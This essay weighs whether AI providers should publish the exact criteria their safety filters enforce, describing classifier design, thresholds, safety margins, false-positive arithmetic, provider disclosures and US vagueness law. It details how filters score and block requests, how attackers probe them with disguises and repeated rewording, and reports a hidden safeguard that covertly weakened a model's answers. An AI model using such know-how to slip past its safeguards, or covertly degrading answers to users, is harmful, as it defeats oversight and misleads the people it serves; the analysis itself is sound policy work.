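# Should AI providers publish the exact criteria their safety filters enforce?

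## What a safety filter enforces and what "exact criteria" means

To limit misuse, companies that offer large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) train them to decline some requests. Many also run safety filters, automated systems separate from the main model that check users' requests or the model's answers and can block, redirect or flag them. The strictest filters target help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks.

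Providers publish some of what their filters enforce and withhold the rest. A biologist may learn that a filter stopped her question because it concerned biology, but not what in the question triggered it. People who want providers to publish more appeal to fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know what a rule forbids before anyone penalises them under it. People who want less published worry that a precise description of a filter also helps people evade it. Both sides argue about the filter's "criteria", but that word covers everything that determines what a filter does, from the name of a category to a number inside the software. An argument that justifies publishing a category's name may not justify publishing that number.

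### From written rules to a blocked request

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published an unusually detailed account of how to build a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule text in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a "constitution". One part lists forbidden content and another lists allowed content. In the example printed in full, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The allowed part is much longer and includes the chemistry of batteries, fireworks and fermentation, laboratory safety, and even "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

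A language model with no training in refusal then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known techniques. The team adds harmless queries and trains a classifier, itself a language model, on the whole collection to score how likely a text is to fall in the forbidden category. The constitution affects the classifier only through the examples and, at most, a short description of the task.

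One classifier scores the user's request. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after each token (a word or part of one) how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. The provider sets a threshold, and the system stops the answer when a score exceeds it.

Readers cannot infer the threshold from the constitution. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while refusals of harmless requests stayed within limits the team had chosen. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on a benchmark of harmless prompts likely to trigger refusals. On single questions, the limit was a 5% refusal rate.

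Anthropic tested the classifiers with thousands of machine-generated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, using disguises that were not in the training examples. Claude withstood 14% of the attacks without the classifiers and 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic was testing its own system, and on a short list of questions. Human attackers adapt as they go, so providers also hold public attack trials.

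Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after testers found attacks in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone. One classifier now judges the answer together with the question. To save computing, a cheap first stage screens all traffic. It is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. In about 5.5% of cases the probe's score passes a threshold and the system calls a costlier classifier, then combines the two scores:

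z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The team ran this version silently beside Claude Sonnet 4.5 through December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The drop from 0.38% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% once its thresholds were reset. The larger gain is in added computing, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no single technique that drew out usable answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI builds its first stage differently. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second check that uses more computing follows.

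### Six layers of criteria

Each step of this process has criteria of its own, and a provider could publish any of them without the others.

| Layer | What it consists of | What publishing it would consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Category names | Labels such as "cyber" or "biology" | A list of labels with a sentence on each |
| Rule text | The written description of forbidden and allowed content | The constitution itself, or an edited version |
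| Boundary examples | Requests near the line, each with a verdict | Worked cases, including allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| Threshold and safety margin | The score at which the filter acts, and the band of probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose | The number, or the error rates the provider accepts and the rough extent of the margin |
| Response | Refusal, transfer to a weaker model, a charge, a warning or suspension of the account | A statement, for each category, of what follows a block |
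| Detection signals | The features and patterns that reveal a disguise or a campaign of misuse | The disguises in the training data, the patterns that monitoring looks for, the records the provider keeps |

Category names are the easiest criteria for a provider to publish and the least useful to users. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer whose request Claude's filter declines receives a label such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation, though for some refusals both fields are empty. The text of the rules is much more informative. For example, the published instructions for Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifier tell it to flag every conversation that teaches the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals. A puzzle enthusiast could trigger that rule and would never guess it from the words "chemical weapons".

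Boundary examples show how the rules apply to specific cases. Anthropic has sorted cybersecurity tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign, with dozens of examples. The two middle groups contain dual-use work, which is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

A threshold published alone would be almost useless to the public, because its meaning depends on the scale of the scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes detectors of hacking misuse, including one type that scores from 0 to 100 and another that reads an unbounded number from inside the model. Each has separate cut-offs for requests and for answers. The researchers set the final cut-offs by the share of harmless sessions they were willing to flag, which is a figure an outsider could understand. A provider can also change a filter's strictness without rewriting its rules.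 The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that counting the middle label, "Controversial", as unsafe brings the verdicts of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifiers closer to those of a stricter policy.

What a filter does with a flagged request matters as much to the user as whether it flags the request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards. Many blocked requests to that model go to a less capable Claude model, which is called fallback, while attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get a plain refusal. A filter can also act without the user knowing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to make visible its safeguards against requests for help building frontier language models, and that a spokesperson apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

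Safety filters can use more than a single message to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never typed can cause a block, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to catch abuse spread over several requests. Sharma and colleagues already treated the layers separately in 2025, publishing a whole constitution and their procedure for setting thresholds but leaving out other details to protect the system.

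### The intended line and the enforced line

A constitution describes where its drafters meant to draw the line, but the enforced line is wherever the trained classifier's score crosses the threshold, and no document contains it. The classifier stores what it learned as a vast set of numerical weights, and it extrapolates for any request unlike its examples. It has the least information to guide it near the line. When Sharma and colleagues built their improved classifiers, they left out one batch of supposedly harmless examples because these were so close to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training. A provider could publish the weights so that anyone could run a text through the classifier and see its score, but this would settle cases one at a time and wouldn't give anyone a rule to read beforehand.

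The gap between a filter's written rules and what it blocks can be very large. The first prototype of Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude's website. The team then applied an improved method to the same constitution, with recalibrated thresholds, more varied training data and a fuller list of allowed topics, and the rate fell to about 1.74%. No one could have told from the forbidden categories which of the two filters was running. The difficulty of a question also affects whether it is blocked. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one, though neither set asks for anything the constitution forbids. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of this gap should shrink as models improve.

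Some of a filter's verdicts depend on chance. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, repeatedly trained classifiers of toxic comments, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for training. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the verdict on roughly 30% of the texts depended on the seed, and the models sometimes disagreed about texts on which human judges were unanimous. The figure is probably lower for a weapons filter, because toxicity is a vaguer category than nerve-agent synthesis and those models were small by today's standards. But the mechanism is the same, so a provider that retrains its classifier on unchanged rules should expect some verdicts to change.

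The wording of a policy still affects how models enforce it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models the written policy of the social network Bluesky in versions of increasing detail. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgement. The models still disagreed on some posts, and when they did, they cited different parts of the same policy. About 40% of its 177 rules were never cited by either of the two models studied most closely.

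Anthropic's biology filter shows the same influence in a live product. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the summer of 2026, it rewrote the filter's constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Rule text is therefore useful for predicting what a filter will do, but neither the user nor the provider can tell in advance from the text where those predictions will be wrong.

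### The safety margin

Part of the distance between the two lines is deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and users sometimes trick them, so it sets them to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign". It calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and someone who finds a small hole in the filter will usually reach only the harmless band, not the dangerous material behind it.

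Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and enlarged it again after researchers at Amazon reported in June 2026 a way of prompting the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's published list of benign uses includes debugging. The company also expects to allow many of the tasks it calls low-risk dual use, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. The filter, working as intended, therefore blocks requests in the margin that the published categories suggest it would allow.

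### Who the filter blocks

A filter with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
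|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, although the filter blocks only one harmless request in 200. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are harmful is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). Cutting f tenfold, to 0.05%, still leaves 84% of blocked requests harmless. Most blocked requests are harmful only when the filter blocks fewer than about one harmless request in 10,500.

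The result depends heavily on p. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that roughly 8% of real chatbot traffic is malicious, and at that rate 94% of the same hypothetical filter's blocks would be correct. But that estimate covers all malicious queries, and requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably far rarer. The 98% figure applies to filters for rare and catastrophic harms, whose criteria providers guard most closely.

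Measurements on real systems follow the same pattern. Majumdar and colleagues ran four models on a random sample of Bluesky posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, and between 31% and 55% of the flagged posts were real violations. On a sample in which 84% broke the rules, the figure was 87% or 88%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that ranks a hijacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time, and found 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were hijacked. The detector's precision was even lower when the normal sessions were hard to tell from hijackings.

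False alarms are therefore concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage points of refusals in general traffic and 3.4 points in ordinary users' conversations about chemistry. These people benefit most from notice of what the filter enforces, since they can reword a question, take it to another tool or apply for looser filtering. They also outnumber the people the filter exists to stop, though that does not prove the threshold wrong, because one answer that helps to make a weapon could do more damage than 50,000 needless refusals. Notice for them should describe the safety margin as well as the rule, since a programmer who reads that debugging is allowed may still have a debugging request blocked. It should also explain what happens after a refusal. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its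 filter refuses before any answer appears, on the ground that it sees few false positives in that category, so biologists who are wrongly refused are charged too.

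## What AI providers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run strict filters on cybersecurity and biology and describe them publicly, mostly in help pages and launch announcements. Users can usually find out which broad subject triggered a block and what happens next. The help pages give no cut-off scores and little detail about the patterns the companies monitor for.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
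|---|---|---|
| Category names | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, attempts to copy the model | Cybersecurity and biology |
| Rule text | One research classifier's constitution in full, descriptions for the live filters | The Model Spec, which covers the model and leaves out the filters |
| Boundary examples | Dozens of cybersecurity tasks in four groups, a few for biology | Worked examples in the Model Spec, short advice on narrowing a request |
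| Threshold and safety margin | The existence of the margin and its size relative to earlier models | That thresholds exist |
| Response | Switch of model, refusal or charge, by category and product | Delay, withheld answer, checks on the whole account |
| Detection signals | Some monitoring methods and their error rates | That recent activity on the account counts |

### Categories and examples

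In July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity tasks into four groups and sets out what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block.

| Group | Some of Anthropic's examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
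| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it, disaster planning | Allow, and count any block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic orders the groups by how much attackers gain compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but attackers gain far more from them. Professional security testers do high-risk tasks every day. Their work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with whose permission, and a filter can't establish either from the text of a request. A penetration tester can learn from the list, before she starts, that she needs another tool or verified access, though she can't use it to reword her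 request into an allowed one.

Some entries are hard to apply in advance. Looking for vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models could not find them, and low-risk if they could. A programmer who asks Claude to search his code doesn't know which flaws it contains or which of them another model would catch. The classification also changes whenever another company releases a better model. The entries on malware raise a similar problem. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but allows reverse engineering it, and an analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch it run in a laboratory is doing both.

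Anthropic also lists activities outside the scope of these classifiers, including fraud, cheating in games, solving CAPTCHAs and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. It says that separate classifiers block some of these and that it considers others harmless, but it doesn't specify which. So a developer knows that the cybersecurity filter should ignore CAPTCHA-solving, but not whether another filter will block it. Anthropic describes all the examples as "current intended behavior" and warns that the classifiers may change.

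OpenAI gives users advice, whereas Anthropic gives them a list. In a June 2026 help page, OpenAI suggests that people whose cybersecurity requests fail ask for a defensive outcome and omit exploit details they don't need. For biology, it suggests focusing on safety, prevention or analysis and leaving out procedural detail. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Because the advice is to ask for less, it is useful to an honest user but of little use to someone who needs the exploit.

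### Rule text

Anthropic published the full constitution of its research classifier for chemical weapons in 2025. When it rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026, it published only a description of the new text, in its 7 August announcement of the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. Anthropic had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new text. Users could now expect answers about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and doctors could expect more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model.

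These descriptions help in clear cases, such as a student revising for an exam or a chemist designing new toxins. But a doctor asking how a drug overdose damages the liver has a question that is both clinical and toxicological, and only the constitution or a set of worked examples could show her how Anthropic meant to treat it. Anthropic gave no reason in the announcement for leaving out the constitution's text. It did warn that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and it explained why the two are hard to separate: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

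Anthropic recorded on its help page that it updated the classifier on its own products on 6 August and that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would follow. For a time, the same model was subject to different criteria depending on where a customer had bought access.

OpenAI's main public rules for how its models should behave are in the Model Spec, which it first released in 2024 and revises in public. The document contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can, and short worked examples of borderline cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Providing the plan is marked as compliant, and asking the user to justify the business ethically first is marked as a violation.

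OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not the methods that produce it. It covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as monitoring and policy enforcement, and it does not record every internal policy distinction. A user whose request was blocked by a filter can't look up the filter's rule there. The Spec is also partly a target, because OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

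OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Spec would also support publishing more about the filters. The company argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it, and that a public target for the model's behavior helps them tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A biologist whose request is refused has the same need whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it, and she may not be able to tell which happened.

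Some classifiers work directly from rule text that a person can read. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that read a developer's plain-language policy along with each text to be classified, then give a verdict and their reasoning. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers similarly use a list of hazard categories with short definitions, which developers can edit. The operator of such a filter could publish all the rule text the classifier reads. Its verdicts would still depend on a model's interpretation, and models that received the same Bluesky policy disagreed about some posts. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and reading a policy for every request takes more computing. Neither release disclosed anything about the rules that OpenAI and Meta apply to their own products. Meta's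 internal standards for its chatbots became public through a leak.

### Thresholds

Anthropic describes its thresholds only in words, by explaining the safety margin. OpenAI gives less detail. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer may temporarily lose access to a model "if certain thresholds are met" while OpenAI reviews the activity. These thresholds now apply to more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which is its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity risk it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

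Providers disclose much more about the thresholds of their filters for everyday offensive content. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its Azure content filter sorted hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content into four severity levels, from safe to high. Microsoft described each level, with examples, and told customers that the filter blocked the medium and high levels unless they changed the setting. Google offered similar adjustable filters to developers building on its Gemini models, but these acted on how likely a text was to be harmful rather than how severe the harm was, and the developer chose the cut-off.

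Microsoft and Google had a commercial reason to explain these scales, since customers can't choose a setting without knowing what it means. These filters also carry lower stakes than a weapons filter, because missing an insult does little damage, while missing instructions for a nerve agent might do a great deal. The two companies' practice shows that a threshold can be explained in terms outsiders understand, but it is weak evidence that doing so would be safe for a weapons filter.

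### After a block

Both companies explain their responses to a flagged request in more detail than any other layer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a flagged request in the apps passes to a Claude Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the developer API, the request fails by default, but developers can opt in to automatic fallback.

According to the current help page, biology requests and requests about frontier AI development go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation instead.

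Anthropic charges for requests it refuses before any output if they involve biology, frontier AI development or distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Someone who sends thousands of variants of a request to find out exactly what the filter blocks pays for every one. Refusals before any output are free in the other categories, including cybersecurity. When a filter stops an answer partway, the user pays for the text the model had already read and written, and a replacement answer from Opus costs extra.

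Under its billing rule, Anthropic charges only where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Readers can infer that the cybersecurity filter has a higher false positive rate than the biology filter, although the help page gives neither rate.

OpenAI's filters more often slow a request down. When a request touches on cybersecurity or biology, an additional automated check may run before or during the answer. After the check, the answer continues or the user sees a notice that OpenAI can't show the content. OpenAI tells users that the notice alone doesn't mean they have broken its policies. They can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model, without the additional check.

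If OpenAI's systems detect that an account has recently sent a high volume of requests that look risky, they may also run the check on every request from that account to the more capable GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI gives no figure for "high volume". It also gives no fixed duration, because new risky activity extends the period. It planned to share these flags between ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a security researcher's work on exploits in Codex might slow their unrelated requests in ChatGPT. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the programming interface.

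For its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of the switch, but OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other products within days. It also planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. The June 2026 version of the page still describes both kinds of checks.

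### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a company reports a model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic said it would deliberately make Fable 5 less effective at helping users build frontier language models, including designing the infrastructure that trains them or the chips they run on. The model would still answer these requests. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, this one "will not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over the request.

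The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted the passage the next day. In it, Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, fine-tune a small set of the model's parameters, or use steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adding a pattern to its internal numbers. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and a technical measure would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

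Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman 2026, Fortune) collected the main criticisms. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way, a criticism he also published in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI attacked the restriction itself. He argued that if the aim was to slow the development of AI by AI, the company with the best model should stop using it to develop AI and let everyone else have it. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power.

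Other commentators judged the secrecy and the restriction separately. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable 5, and criticised only the secrecy. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy and also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. On 11 June it replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of revisions.

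Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anyone who sees that a request was blocked can keep changing it until a version gets through, and making a filter withstand these attempts takes time. A hidden filter gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

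This reasoning concerns the decision on a particular request. Anthropic had already published the category, examples of the tasks it covered and the techniques it would use against them. It did not tell users when the safeguard had acted, which is what an honest user most needs to know. An engineer whose question is wrongly blocked by a visible filter can rephrase it, complain or use another model, but if he receives a deliberately weakened answer, he may build on it. He also has no reason to report a mistake, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked how few false positives there were.

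An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that, once the safeguard was visible, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By September, after the filter had been visible for three months, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. The help page gives no figure, so the visible filter may still be less precise than the hidden one would have been. But the low ranking suggests that the extra errors came largely from the hurry to release the model.

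### Monitoring

Anthropic has disclosed much more about how it detects misuse than about what it looks for. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method the company has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

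The method flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two of Anthropic's automated systems, so they don't show how much misuse escaped both. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

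They illustrate the instruction as "something like" a request to reflect on the safety of the conversation, but do not print its exact wording. A user can learn from this that Claude's assessment covers the whole conversation and may lead to human review, but not what raises the priority score.

### Published figures on enforcement

The broadest comparison of companies predates all of the 2026 documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41. Developers did better on acceptable use policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a model, earning 69% of the available points.

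That average combines high scores for publishing rules with much lower scores for publishing how companies enforce them. Of the five indicators on these policies, two cover who may use the model and for which purposes, and all 13 companies earned both points. The other three cover enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and differences between regions, and the companies together earned 19 of 39 possible points on them.

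| Company | Score on acceptable use policy | Points on the three harder indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Google | 80% | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 60% | 1 of 3 |
| xAI | 60% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 40% | 0 of 3 |

Microsoft declined to take part. All of the 13 companies earned the same two of the five points. Anthropic was the only one to earn all five, and Meta was the only one to earn just those two.

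A full score is a modest achievement. The enforcement indicators cover whether a company describes its methods and releases statistics, but not how often it blocks harmless requests. The 2025 edition also replaced two earlier indicators, on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions to users and whether users can appeal, with the ones on statistics and regional differences. A company could therefore earn every point without explaining its enforcement decisions to users.

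Wan and colleagues found even less information that outsiders could use to check whether safeguards work. Of the 13 companies, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how effective their measures against misuse and other risks were, and none released the code and prompts needed to repeat such tests.

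## Fair notice and the law of vague prohibitions

American courts have spent more than a century deciding how clearly a government must state a prohibition before it may punish people for breaking it. The US Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has held that a criminal law people cannot understand violates that guarantee. Lawyers call such a law "void for vagueness". The doctrine binds governments, not private companies, so users cannot rely on it to sue over a safety filter. But judges applying it have had to work out why people need notice of a rule and how much notice is enough, and the case for publishing a filter's criteria depends on the same two questions.

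### Why courts strike down vague laws

The basic test for vagueness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Each day they paid less could bring a fine or months in prison. A company building a bridge paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner demanded $3.60, although his own survey had found local employers paying anything from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court found that there was no single current rate and that nobody could say where the "locality" ended. It held that a law is invalid when people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Technical terms can pass this test if the people subject to the law know them, so a rule for chemists may use terms that only chemists understand.

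A vague law also gives too much power to the people who enforce it. *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance that made criminals of "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and people strolling about "without any lawful purpose or object". Police had arrested two white women and two black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto", an offence the ordinance did not list. The officers said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into several times, but they had no evidence of a break-in that night. They charged another man with loitering for standing in a driveway, though they admitted he stood there only because they had ordered him to. The Court struck the ordinance down because an ordinary person could not tell what it forbade and because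 the police could use it against anyone they disliked.

Eleven years later, in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court called the limit on enforcers the more important part of the doctrine. A California law required people the police stopped on suspicion to produce "credible and reliable" identification. Officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years, and prosecutors won one conviction. The state's lawyers said that a jogger without papers might satisfy one officer by giving his name and address, while another officer might question him about his route. The law set no standard for what a suspect had to do, so the officer on the spot decided whether the suspect had broken it. The Court used similar reasoning against a Chicago loitering ordinance in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999).

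Vague laws that affect speech do additional harm because cautious people stay silent even when the law would allow them to speak. The Court wrote in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that citizens unsure of a boundary "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if it were clearly marked. Courts therefore test such laws more strictly.

In *Grayned*, the Court nevertheless upheld an ordinance that banned people next to a school in session from wilfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its peace. In April 1969, about 200 people marched beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after its principal failed to act on black students' complaints. A court convicted one of them, Richard Grayned, under the ordinance. The Supreme Court called the question close. It wrote that we can never expect "mathematical certainty" from language, but admitted that "tends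 to disturb" might have been too imprecise by itself. Illinois courts had read similar words narrowly, however, and the Court expected them to apply this ordinance only to actual or imminent disruption. The ban also covered a definite place and time, and anyone could judge a disturbance by comparing it with the school's normal activities.

More recently, in Johnson v. United States (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that required at least 15 years in prison for illegal gun possession if the offender had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". That part of the law counted any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. After nine years of trying to apply this test, the Court concluded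 that it was too vague. The government argued that some crimes would clearly qualify, but the Court held that a few easy cases do not save a vague law. It had earlier struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable.

### What loosens the test

*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) is the Court's main explanation of when a law may be less precise. The case concerned a Chicago-area village's ordinance requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes, asked the village attorney which of its goods the ordinance covered. He advised the owner to clear one section of the store "for his protection". The owner removed key chains, earrings and glove stretchers along with the pipes, and then sued.

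The Court upheld the ordinance and gave several reasons to tolerate imprecision. Businesses can be expected to look up the rules before they act, and they can often ask an official what a rule means. The village let anyone petition for an official interpretation, but Flipside had not done so. Mistakes about a law's meaning also do less harm when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. And a law that punishes only people who intend the forbidden result is less likely to trap the innocent. The shop's experience shows a weakness in this reasoning, though, because when the owner did ask, he was told to remove far more than the ordinance covered.

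The categories are crude. Rice calls them "blunt categorizations" in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, and the Court has looked beyond the label "civil". In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport a man from the Philippines, a lawful US resident since 1992, over two burglary convictions. It argued that a looser test applied because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices answered that deportation is so severe that the strictest test applies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whose vote made the majority, doubted that civil cases should usually get less protection. Kevin Johnson (2020), in *Crime Based Removal Provision is Unconstitutionally Vague*, quotes Gorsuch's comparison with a citizen who loses his home or "a business license essential to his family's living".

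The vagueness doctrine does not always apply to rules that only guide officials. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), a judge had sentenced Travis Beckles to 30 years under federal sentencing guidelines with the same wording that the Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States*. The Court held that nobody can challenge these guidelines as vague, because they only advise judges on choosing a sentence within limits fixed by statute, and the statute gives all the notice required. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Beckles should lose but called the broader ruling "deeply unsound". Judges follow the guidelines, or go below them at the government's request, in over 80% of cases, so the guidelines usually determine how long a defendant spends in prison.

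### Accessible and foreseeable law in Europe

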